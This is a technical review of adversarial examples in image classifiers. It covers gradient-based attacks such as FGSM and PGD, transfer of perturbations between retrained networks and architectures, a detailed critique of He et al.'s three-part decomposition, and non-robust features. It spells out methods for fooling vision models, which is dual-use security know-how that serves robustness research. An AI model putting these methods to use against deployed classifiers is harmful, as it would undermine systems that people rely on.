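# How training noise, architecture and data each shape adversarial perturbations, and whether adversarial examples are artefacts of model geometry

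## What an adversarial direction is and what could determine it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels too faintly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. The change is the *adversarial perturbation*, and the direction in which it moves the input, whatever the size of the change, is the *adversarial direction*.

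Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this about deep neural networks in 2013. They also found that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, even one with a different design, which has proved harder to explain. That suggests the direction comes from something the networks share, most obviously the data. But a perturbation usually works best on the network whose gradients the attacker used, so some of it must depend on that network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or on the random numbers used in its training. If the data mostly determine the direction, adversarial examples are evidence about the data; otherwise there is a case for calling them artefacts of the model, though "artefact" has several meanings.

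### Attacks

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each class; the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where an input $x$ is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The *loss* $L(x,y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on $x$ when the true label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is zero when the classifier assigns probability one to the true label and grows as that probability falls.

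Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

There has to be a limit on the change, or the attacker could simply swap the picture for another. The limit is the *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$. Under an L-infinity budget no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$; under an L2 budget the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation $\delta$ may not exceed $\varepsilon$. For small changes $L(x+\delta,y) \approx L(x,y) + g\cdot\delta$. Within an L-infinity budget the right-hand side is largest when every pixel value moves the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

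$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The L2 version follows the gradient itself, $x' = x + \varepsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$.

They attribute the large effect of such a small step to the number of inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the sign step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a maxout network (one with piecewise-linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

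Real networks are only roughly linear, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced such an iteration, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it as *projected gradient descent*, or PGD:

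$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. For L-infinity, the projection clips every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For L2, the step follows the normalised gradient, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$.

Both formulas describe *untargeted* attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong label. A *targeted* attack aims at a chosen class $c$, so the sign of the step flips to lower the loss for that class. The one-step form is $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,c))$, and targeted PGD flips the sign of its step in the same way. ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has many closely related classes, so an untargeted attack on it may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin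 and colleagues therefore targeted the class that the network considered least likely.

### Measuring transfer

*Transfer* is a perturbation's success against a model other than the one the attacker computed it for. One common measure is the *fooling ratio*, which *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) defines as the proportion of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. Other papers report the error rate, which also counts images the model already misclassified, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

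*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example of perturbations transferring between models. The image classifier Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of unaltered ImageNet images. One-step perturbations computed on Inception v3 itself raise the error to 69.6%, and those computed on a different architecture, Inception v4, raise it to 43.8%, so a little under half of the added error transfers. The paper also reports that iterated attacks fool the model they target more often than one-step attacks do, but transfer less often. Plausibly, the extra steps fit the perturbation to details that other models lack.

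An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models whose outputs, losses or gradients are averaged. Attacking an ensemble of retrained copies of a model is the main way to find out which details of a perturbation are specific to one copy.

### Training noise

Two networks with the same architecture and training data will still differ because of *training noise*, which means everything random in a training run. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists sources including the initial weights, the shuffling of the training examples, random augmentation such as flipping images, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and low-level operations on graphics processors, whose results vary slightly from run to run. This hardware noise has no seed, so one can only turn it off, which reduced speed by about 15% with the library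 they tested. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on a graphics processor with everything else fixed had different weights within 100 steps, while the same precautions on an ordinary processor removed all disagreement. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also lists the random split of the data, but a new split changes the training data, so its effects belong with those of the data.

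The usual experiment retrains with a new random seed, which typically changes the initial weights, shuffling, augmentation and dropout together. Earlier studies ranked the effects of these sources in conflicting orders. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 CIFAR-10 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images whichever source varied, including hardware noise, and on 10.7% when all of them varied. Changing the last binary digit of a single initial weight produced roughly as much variability. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated this last result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Papers that mention only "random initialization" are therefore probably measuring nearly all of training noise. However, these results are for predictions on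 ordinary images, and adversarial directions could be more sensitive to one source than to another.

Retrained copies of a network have about the same overall accuracy. Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, each for 64 passes through the data, and test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, most of it due to the finite test set. But the copies differ a great deal on individual images. For example, 36.2% of them labelled one test image correctly. The decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) evidently shifts near particular inputs from run to run, even when overall accuracy barely changes.

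### One input, many adversarial directions

Although an attack returns only one vector, an input has many adversarial directions. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many to expect.

Suppose that a misclassification needs the loss to rise by $\gamma$. To first order, any perturbation $r$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ with $g\cdot r \ge \gamma$ will do. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many such perturbations can be mutually orthogonal. Write $a = \gamma/(\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2)$ for the fraction of the steepest possible rise that is enough (the paper prints this ratio upside down). The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. If $k$ vectors each have a cosine of at least $a$, then $ka^2 \le 1$. Spreading the vectors evenly around $g$ reaches the bound, so in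 an input space of $d$ dimensions

$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/a^2\rfloor,\ d\big).$$

If a fifth of the steepest rise is enough, 25 orthogonal directions work. Doubling the budget roughly quadruples the count.

Their measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and the data were MNIST. With an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 orthogonal adversarial directions per image for a fully connected network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper one. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 fooled the second network. The same year, in their paper on ensemble training, Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, Inception v3, and found more than 50 orthogonal directions for 30% of the ImageNet images they tried. In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and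 Goibert (2023) later studied theoretically the conditions under which a low-dimensional subspace contains adversarial perturbations at all.

Counts of this kind cover only directions that are partly aligned with the gradient. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same MNIST or CIFAR-10 image. The runs ended at many different perturbations with almost the same loss, at angles close to 90° to one another, and some pointed against the gradient at the original image. Only the starting point differed between these runs. Comparing perturbations from two networks by their angle therefore requires fixing the attack's starting point, because otherwise the comparison will partly measure the attack's randomness.

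Even then, a large angle between two networks' adversarial directions doesn't show that each direction works on only one network. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different image classifiers were almost orthogonal for most images, although adversarial examples do transfer between such models. Both can be true because two networks can share a broad set of adversarial directions but differ in which one is steepest. So "this direction depends on training noise" could mean that the direction works on only one trained network, or that it also works on others but the attack found it because of details specific to one network. Distinguishing between these requires a transfer test.

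### The three-part hypothesis

He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, proposed that a perturbation is a sum of three parts:

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{noise}} + \delta_{\text{arch}} + \delta_{\text{data}}.$$

The components transfer differently. The *noise-dependent component* fools the attacked network but not retrained copies of the same architecture. The *architecture-dependent component* also fools retrained copies but is less effective on other architectures. The *data-dependent component* works across seeds and architectures. He et al. estimate the components by attacking several retrained networks at once. Their work extends a two-component version by Wu et al., whose reviewers found the idea interesting but unsupported.

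They consider it clear that nothing else could contribute, and their list of causes is nearly complete. It omits the training recipe (the optimiser, the number of epochs) and the attack settings, both of which an experiment can hold fixed. But even a complete list of causes would not mean that their effects are additive. The same change of seed might move the boundary a long way in one architecture and hardly at all in another, which would be an interaction not attributable to either the seed or the architecture alone.

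We can always write a perturbation as a sum of this form by averaging it over seeds and architectures, calling the average the data part, and assigning the remainder to the other two parts. The equation then holds by definition, so it doesn't explain anything. The testable claim is that each part, applied on its own, fools the networks it should and fails on the rest.

### Three meanings of "artefact"

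Calling adversarial examples artefacts can mean that they exploit quirks of a single training run. If so, a perturbation made for one network should fail on a copy trained with another seed, and averaging over many copies should remove its effect. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with twelve MNIST networks, using different seeds for the initial weights, dropout masks and data batches. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble and still 87.9% on those aimed at one member, so quirks of a single run cannot have been the main cause.

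However, the perturbation budget was large, at a quarter of the pixel range, and a long step can overshoot small differences between networks. Tramèr and colleagues measured L2 distances on MNIST, where their budget was 5. The nearest boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary differed by only 0.32. If part of the adversarial direction depends on training noise and matters at small budgets, it could easily go unnoticed in a test with such a large budget.

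Alternatively, the architecture may favour certain decision boundaries regardless of the seed. The perturbation should then remain effective on retrained copies of the model but not on other architectures. Averaging over seeds would therefore preserve it, and only averaging over architectures would remove it.

The third meaning is geometric, and it is the hardest to define. In this sense, the adversarial direction follows from how a model arranges its decision boundaries or internal features, without a matching pattern in the data. Goodfellow's argument that many small changes add up is of this type. *The data-driven transferable adversarial space* (Liu and Canu, 2025) notes that later work on the geometry has linked adversarial directions to regions where the data are sparse.

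Under this meaning, a perturbation may or may not transfer between networks. If the arrangement varies with the seed, for instance because a crowded layer forces different features to overlap, the perturbation will appear specific to one run. If all networks settle on much the same arrangement, it will transfer to all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that networks do share an arrangement, each resembling the linear classifier learned from the same training set. In their test, when a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. Agreement between the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, was 54.3%.

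Broad transfer is therefore evidence against a quirk of one training run or a bias of one architecture, but it does not rule out a geometric explanation. We would also expect broad transfer if perturbations exploit *non-robust features*, patterns in the data that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists both kinds of explanation for transfer, including linearity and shared subspaces among the geometric ones and reliance on weak features among the others. Poor transfer is also ambiguous. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both are trained on the same data.

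## Splitting a perturbation by attacking retrained models

The idea that a perturbation has separable parts began with two parts, though a later version has three. Lei Wu, Zhanxing Zhu and colleagues suggested in a 2018 manuscript, *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Noise Reduced Gradient*, that one part of a perturbation is specific to the model's initialisation and another depends on the data, and that transfer comes mainly from the data-dependent part. He et al. objected that the manuscript gave no theory or experiments to support this.

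The attack that Wu and Zhu's group proposed couldn't have tested the idea that a perturbation has two parts. It averages the gradient over many slightly noised copies of the input, which smooths out small irregularities in one network's loss. But even a smooth loss can rise most steeply in a direction specific to that network, and averaging over nearby inputs won't remove that direction. The revised version, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), attributes the better transfer to the smoothing, and its abstract and introduction no longer mention two parts.

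He and colleagues averaged over retrained networks instead, which does target whatever changes from seed to seed.

### Isolating the noise-dependent component

The method starts with $n$ networks $M_1,\dots,M_n$ that have the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Write $A(x,y,M)$ for the perturbation that an attack on model $M$ returns. An ordinary attack on the first network gives $\delta = A(x,y,M_1)$. A further attack, on the average of all the other networks, gives the noise-reduced perturbation:

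$$\delta_{\text{nr}} \approx A\Big(x,\,y,\,\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} M_j\Big).$$

Leaving $M_1$ out of the average keeps its own quirks out of $\delta_{\text{nr}}$. The noise-dependent component is then what remains of $\delta$ after subtracting its projection onto $\delta_{\text{nr}}$, that is, the part of $\delta$ that lies along $\delta_{\text{nr}}$:

$$\delta_{\text{noise}} \approx \delta - \frac{\delta\cdot\delta_{\text{nr}}}{\lVert\delta_{\text{nr}}\rVert^2}\,\delta_{\text{nr}}.$$

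The two components are orthogonal by construction, so their orthogonality is not a finding. The paper justifies this assumption by arguing that unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal. That argument applies only if the two components are unrelated, which is part of what the paper needs to show.

The paper's appendix gives an argument for why an attack on an average network should return the shared part of the perturbation. Each copy's perturbation is a shared vector plus a noise vector, and the noise vectors average to zero over seeds. By the law of large numbers, the average of many copies' perturbations therefore approaches the shared vector. Finally, the loss of the averaged network equals the average of the networks' losses, and a gradient attack on an average loss returns the average of the separate attacks.

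The assumption that the noise averages to zero is harmless, because we can define the shared vector as the average perturbation over seeds. He and colleagues instead justify it by the initial weights, which are drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero. This is a weak reason, because training is highly nonlinear and symmetric initial weights don't imply symmetric perturbations after training.

The step from losses to averaged networks is wrong. Suppose that one copy gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Their separate losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The gradients differ too. If $p_j$ is the probability that copy $j$ gives the true label and $L_j = -\log p_j$ is its loss, the gradient for the averaged probability $\bar p$ is

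$$\nabla(-\log \bar p) = \frac{\sum_j p_j\,\nabla L_j}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

So the copy at 0.9 counts nine times as much as the copy at 0.1, and copies that the attack has already fooled hardly count. Averaging the losses would weight all copies equally. The paper doesn't specify whether it averages probabilities or the raw scores used to compute them, but the claimed equality fails in both cases because cross-entropy isn't linear in either.

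The last step fails because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose three copies have gradients of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 at some pixel. The average gradient is positive, so an attack on the average loss brightens the pixel. Three separate attacks would brighten it once and darken it twice, so the average of their steps darkens it.

The noise-reduced perturbation is therefore a single perturbation that raises the loss of many copies together, rather than an average of perturbations. Its optimisation gives the most weight to the copies it does not yet fool. This is a reasonable property for a shared component, but the algebra does not guarantee that subtracting this perturbation leaves only what training noise contributed.

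### Results on fresh copies

The main experiment by He and colleagues used the first 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, ten sign steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This budget is about 4 of the 255 brightness levels, far below the quarter of the pixel range used in Goodfellow's ensemble test. They trained ten copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, attacked one and averaged the other nine. They then tested the perturbations on five more copies not used in any attack, and repeated the experiment with DenseNet121, a deeper network with many more connections between layers. The figures are fooling ratios.

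| Network | Perturbation | Attacked copy | Nine averaged copies | Five fresh copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 68.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| ResNet18 | Noise-reduced | 63.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| ResNet18 | Noise-dependent | 60.2% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| DenseNet121 | Ordinary | 70.0% | 47.1% | 49.8% |
| DenseNet121 | Noise-reduced | 64.3% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet121 | Noise-dependent | 64.9% | 27.1% | 29.6% |

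The noise-dependent component of a ResNet18 perturbation fools the network the perturbation was made for three times as often as it fools a retrained copy. The noise-reduced perturbation fools that original network almost as often as the full perturbation does, even though the averaged attack never used that network. The hypothesis predicts both results, and neither depends on the faulty derivation. The paper describes this way of splitting perturbations as the first method for constructing adversarial examples with especially low transfer. Preetum Nakkiran later built non-transferring examples with an attack designed for the purpose.

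Still, 20.3% is not close to zero. It's hard to judge how much of it comes from the leftover shared component, because the paper has no baseline for random perturbations of the same size.

The proportion that transfers depends heavily on the budget. At a budget of 0.01, the ordinary perturbation fooled the attacked ResNet18 on 39.0% of images and fresh copies on 14.4%. At 0.06, it fooled them on 81.2% and 73.6%. The noise-dependent component fooled fresh copies on 5.3% of images at the smaller budget and 40.0% at the larger one. A perturbation that fools only the model from one training run at four brightness levels may therefore fool many copies at eight. These results support the suspicion that large-budget tests, like Goodfellow's on MNIST, hide most of the effect of training noise.

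More attack steps did not make perturbations more specific to the attacked network. Going from 5 steps to 100 raised the ordinary perturbation's success on the attacked network from 65.2% to 72.9%, and on the averaged copies from 43.4% to 48.6%, so the ratio stayed at two thirds. If iterated attacks transfer less in other experiments because they fit details of the attacked model, those details probably don't vary with the seed. Wu and colleagues compared architectures on ImageNet and found that multi-step attacks usually transferred better than one-step attacks.

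### How much of a perturbation is noise

He and colleagues also report how an ordinary ResNet18 perturbation divides between the two components. With both components rescaled to length 1,

$$\delta = 1.319\,\hat\delta_{\text{noise}} + 0.386\,\hat\delta_{\text{nr}}.$$

The paper gives these coefficients but not the arithmetic in the rest of this subsection. Since the components are orthogonal, the squared length of $\delta$ is $1.319^2 + 0.386^2 = 1.740 + 0.149 = 1.889$. The noise-dependent component accounts for about 92% of this squared length and the noise-reduced direction for about 8%.

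The 92% is probably too high, because nine copies are too few to average out the noise, and any noise left in $\delta_{\text{nr}}$ tilts it away from the true shared direction. To estimate the size of the error, assume that

- every copy's perturbation is the same shared vector plus its own noise vector;
- the noise vectors are equally long, and orthogonal to the shared vector and to one another;
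- attacking nine copies together is equivalent to averaging nine perturbations.

We already know that the last assumption is only roughly right. Let $s$ be the shared fraction of an ordinary perturbation's squared length, and set that squared length to 1. Averaging nine copies leaves one ninth of the noise variance, so the average has squared length $s + (1-s)/9$. Its dot product with $\delta$ is just $s$, since the noise vectors contribute nothing. The projection of $\delta$ onto the average therefore has squared length

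$$\frac{s^2}{s + (1-s)/9} = 0.079,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.135$. On these assumptions, the shared part makes up about 13.5% of the squared length, and training noise 86.5%.

The same numbers imply that the noise-reduced perturbation is about 42% noise by squared length, so subtracting the projection removes only 58% of the shared vector. The remaining 42% stays in the component labelled "noise" and can still fool fresh copies. Averaging fewer copies would leave more of the shared vector there, 62% with four copies and 76% with two.

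The paper's ablation on the number of models is consistent with this. The noise-dependent component fooled fresh copies on 29.2% of images when the method used three networks in all (apparently one attacked and two averaged), 24.6% with five and 20.3% with ten. The noise-reduced perturbation also shows a direct sign of leftover noise. With three networks, it fooled the averaged copies on 62.1% of images but fresh ones on only 51.9%. The difference shrank to 2.4 points with ten networks.

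Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) provide a rough independent check in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 copies of each network, computed the gradient of the class scores with respect to the pixels, and divided the length of the average gradient by the total standard deviation across copies. This ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 in their main comparisons, so the variation between copies was larger than the part they shared. The shared part makes up roughly 14% to 24% of the gradient's squared length, after correcting for the noise left in an average of 30 copies.

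That is close to 13.5%, but the agreement shouldn't be taken too seriously, because gradients of class scores aren't perturbations and the ratio depends on how the network is trained. When Woerl and colleagues retrained ResNet18 with plain stochastic gradient descent, the ratio rose to 0.79, which makes the shared part about 37%. They also gave every copy the same initial weights, which raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830. Much of the variation therefore comes from batch order and other randomness during training, as Summers and Dinneen found for predictions.

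A shared part that makes up 13.5% of the squared length can still account for a lot of transfer. To first order, the rise in loss depends on the perturbation's length along a direction, and the shared vector has 37% of the full perturbation's length. Under the same assumptions, the cosine between the perturbations of two retrained copies would be only about 0.135, an angle of 82°. Yet an ordinary perturbation fools fresh copies on nearly half of the images. This is the situation described earlier, in which networks share many adversarial directions but differ in which is steepest.

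### Changing the mixture

If most of an ordinary perturbation's length lies in directions peculiar to one network, mixing its components in different proportions might improve transfer with little drawback. He et al. tested this on ResNet18. They added the unit-length components in chosen ratios, then moved every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the mixture's sign. They did the same with the ordinary perturbation.

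| Weight of noise-reduced to noise-dependent component | Attacked copy | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbation (about 0.3 to 1 before the sign step) | 69.8% | 51.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 69.8% | 56.4% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| 2 to 1 | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| Noise-reduced only | 65.8% | 65.1% |

Making the noise-reduced component one and a half times as large as the noise-dependent one loses 0.4 points on the attacked network and gains almost 12 on fresh copies. So most of the noise-dependent component in an ordinary perturbation seems unnecessary, even for fooling the network it was computed on. The result is weaker evidence about whether the components simply add together, because the sign step discards the sizes of the pixel changes and the final perturbation is no longer a sum of the two components.

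He and colleagues also varied how much of the projection they subtracted by multiplying it by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the ordinary perturbation unchanged, and $\alpha = 1$ is the standard method. If the standard method isolates the noise perfectly, the gap in fooling rate between the attacked network and the averaged copies should be widest at $\alpha = 1$. It was widest at $\alpha = 1.2$, where the component fooled the attacked network on 51.9% of images and the averaged copies on 11.3%, a gap of 40.6 points. At $\alpha = 1$ the rates were 52.7% and 16.6%, a gap of 36.1 points. The researchers conclude that their decomposition may only approximate the true components.

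The row for $\alpha = 1$ describes the same calculation as the main experiment, but its figures differ from the 60.2% and 19.8% reported there. The rows for the ordinary and noise-reduced perturbations match the main experiment exactly, so a different set of networks is unlikely to be the reason. The authors may have rescaled the component differently, but they don't explain the difference. With the main experiment's figures, the gap at $\alpha = 1$ would be 40.4 points, practically the same as at 1.2. The standard error of a fooling ratio measured on 2,000 images is about one point, so the ablation is poor evidence that 1.2 is better.

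Values of $\alpha$ above 1 also change what the test measures. They subtract more than the whole projection, so the remaining perturbation points partly against the noise-reduced direction, which should lower the loss of other copies. At $\alpha = 2$ the perturbation fooled the averaged copies on only 7.2% of images, but some of that low transfer comes from this reversed component rather than from the absence of a shared one.

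### Separating architecture from data

The noise-reduced perturbation still mixes the architecture-dependent and data-dependent components. To separate them, He and colleagues apply the same idea one level up, averaging over architectures. Let $\bar M^i$ be the average of several retrained copies of architecture $i$, and let the attack start from $\delta_{\text{nr}}$ instead of from the unaltered image:

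$$\delta_{\text{data}} \approx \mathbb{E}_i\big[A(x,\,y,\,\bar M^i;\ \text{start } \delta_{\text{nr}})\big],\qquad
\delta_{\text{arch}} \approx \delta_{\text{nr}} - \frac{\delta_{\text{nr}}\cdot\delta_{\text{data}}}{\lVert\delta_{\text{data}}\rVert^2}\,\delta_{\text{data}}.$$

Starting from $\delta_{\text{nr}}$ keeps the search near the perturbation being split, since an attack on another architecture could otherwise easily find an unrelated one. But the "data-dependent" component of an image then depends on which architecture the calculation started with.

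They used four convolutional networks: ResNet18, DenseNet121, GoogLeNet and SENet18. For each source architecture, they attacked four copies of it to get the noise-reduced perturbation. They attacked twelve other networks, four from each of the remaining architectures, to get the data-dependent component. The tests used four new copies of every architecture.

| Source | Component | Source copies used in the attack | Fresh source copies | Fresh copies of the other three |
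|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Noise-reduced | 60.9% | 59.4% | 50.7% |
| ResNet18 | Data-dependent | 54.6% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| ResNet18 | Architecture-dependent | 52.4% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet121 | Noise-reduced | 62.8% | 62.9% | 47.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Data-dependent | 58.4% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| DenseNet121 | Architecture-dependent | 54.1% | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| GoogLeNet | Noise-reduced | 65.3% | 65.7% | 41.9% |
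| GoogLeNet | Data-dependent | 59.5% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| GoogLeNet | Architecture-dependent | 57.9% | 44.8% | 26.2% |
| SENet18 | Noise-reduced | 53.8% | 53.2% | 49.0% |
| SENet18 | Data-dependent | 55.7% | 54.8% | 63.8% |
| SENet18 | Architecture-dependent | 47.1% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

For every source, the architecture-dependent component fools fresh copies of its own architecture more often than it fools other architectures. The difference is 17.1 points for DenseNet121 and 18.6 for GoogLeNet, but only 6.6 for ResNet18 and 8.8 for SENet18. One likely reason for the smaller differences is that SENet18 and ResNet18 use similar residual blocks, so the "other" architectures for each include one that closely resembles it.

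However, this component also contains a good deal of training noise. If it depended only on the architecture, it would fool fresh copies as often as the copies used in the attack. For ResNet18, the fooling rate falls from 52.4% on the attacked copies to 36.9% on fresh ones. Changing the seed therefore lowers it by 15.5 points, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 6.6. For the other three sources, changing the seed lowers the rate by between 8.5 and 13.1 points. The noise-reduced perturbation itself shows almost no such drop. Presumably, the noise left after averaging four copies matters little while the shared directions are present. Once the method subtracts the data-dependent direction, the leftover noise makes up a larger share of what remains.

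The data-dependent component has the opposite bias. The paper describes it as equally transferable across architectures, which is about right for DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet. But with ResNet18 as the source, its fooling rate is 6.0 points higher on the other architectures than on fresh ResNet18 copies, and with SENet18 the difference is 9.0 points. We'd expect this if the component, which came from attacks on the other three architectures, had picked up some of their architecture-dependent components. Including the source architecture in the average, as the equation requires, would reduce this bias. A cleaner test would use a fifth architecture that was not involved in either attack.

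The data-dependent component also drew on more networks than the noise-reduced perturbation, twelve rather than four, so some of the component's better transfer to other architectures may come from averaging over more seeds. This could explain why it fools fresh SENet18 copies slightly more often (54.8%) than the noise-reduced perturbation computed on SENet18 itself (53.2%).

The derivation assumes that architecture-dependent components average to zero across the architectures, because they should produce "roughly symmetric error vectors". Four convolutional networks are a narrow sample for this assumption. If convolution itself favours certain adversarial directions, all four networks would share them and the method would count them as data-dependent. It would do the same with any peculiarity of the CIFAR-10 training set, since every network learned from the same images. *Gaussian Smoothing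 in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that earlier studies found gradient maps can differ substantially between networks trained on independent samples from one distribution. The "data-dependent" components are therefore those common to these four architectures on this training set, and other models trained for the same task may not share them.

### Evidence from other studies

In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied the variation between retrained copies as part of their work on defence. They trained networks with the same architecture and training process but different initial weights, ran the same attack on each, and plotted where the adversarial examples lay relative to the original image. The adversarial examples were widely scattered, and Wang and colleagues concluded that each network has its own vulnerable spots.

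The plot is weak evidence for a noise-dependent component. It covers two randomly chosen input dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, with distances normalised, and there is no test of whether one network's adversarial examples fool the others. If perturbations from different copies have a cosine similarity of about 0.135, such a plot would look scattered even though the perturbations often transfer.

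Wang and colleagues' defence divides a network into blocks, each with several parallel channels whose weights are trained separately. The network uses a randomly selected channel in each block every time it processes an input, so an attacker needs a perturbation that works on many combinations of channels. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, targeted PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time against the version with 30 channels in each of two blocks, but always succeeded against defences based on dropout or added Gaussian noise. The defence reduced test accuracy by at most 0.48 points.

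They also computed perturbations on one fixed combination of channels and tried them on the switching network, which is close to a transfer test. These perturbations worked less well than those computed on the switching network directly. This is consistent with the noise-reduced perturbation working better than the ordinary one, although the combinations share some weights, so they are more alike than independently retrained copies. The attacks were also targeted, and targeted perturbations generally transfer less than untargeted ones.

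The 2018 paper and its 2019 revision remain the only direct evidence for the full three-part decomposition. He and colleagues trained their networks for only 10 epochs, citing limited computing power, and don't report the networks' accuracy. Such short training may exaggerate the differences between copies by leaving the decision boundary unsettled, or understate them by stopping before the copies have had time to diverge.

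Huang, Katsman and colleagues' *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They trained the same four architectures to test accuracies of 94.6% to 95.6% but did not repeat the decomposition. Their method strengthens an existing perturbation's effect on one of the network's intermediate layers, which improves transfer without retrained copies. They also define an image's "best transfer direction" as the direction of the perturbation that fools the most networks in a large, varied collection. This is similar in purpose to the data-dependent component, but it does not assume that perturbations add.

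Most later work on ensembles has had the same practical aim. For example, *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Xiong, 2022) treats the variation in gradients between models as an obstacle that can lead an attack to a poor solution, and reduces it to improve transfer. The computer-science bibliography DBLP lists He and colleagues' paper as a preprint, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no published replication or direct extension of it.

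## Training on perturbed images to test whether they carry features of the data

He and colleagues counted a component of a perturbation as data-dependent if it fooled several architectures. This evidence is indirect because the networks could share a weakness unrelated to how the classes differ. A more direct test is to train a new network on the perturbations and see whether it can classify ordinary images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and concluded that models are vulnerable because they rely on real but fragile patterns in the data.

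### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas et al. state their definitions for two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A *feature* is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance over the data. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after an attacker has changed every input in the worst way the budget allows:

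$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, but an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

For example, suppose two classes differ along two directions. In the first, the class means lie at +1 and −1, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the means and standard deviations are ten times smaller. After scaling, both features are equally predictive, with a correlation of 0.71 with the label. A perturbation of length 0.2 lowers the first correlation only to 0.57 but reverses the second to −0.71. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives the second direction ten times the weight of the first, to compensate for its smaller signal. The paper proves a general version for Gaussian classes, in which vulnerability comes from a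 mismatch between the distance metric defined by the data and the one used to limit the attacker's perturbations.

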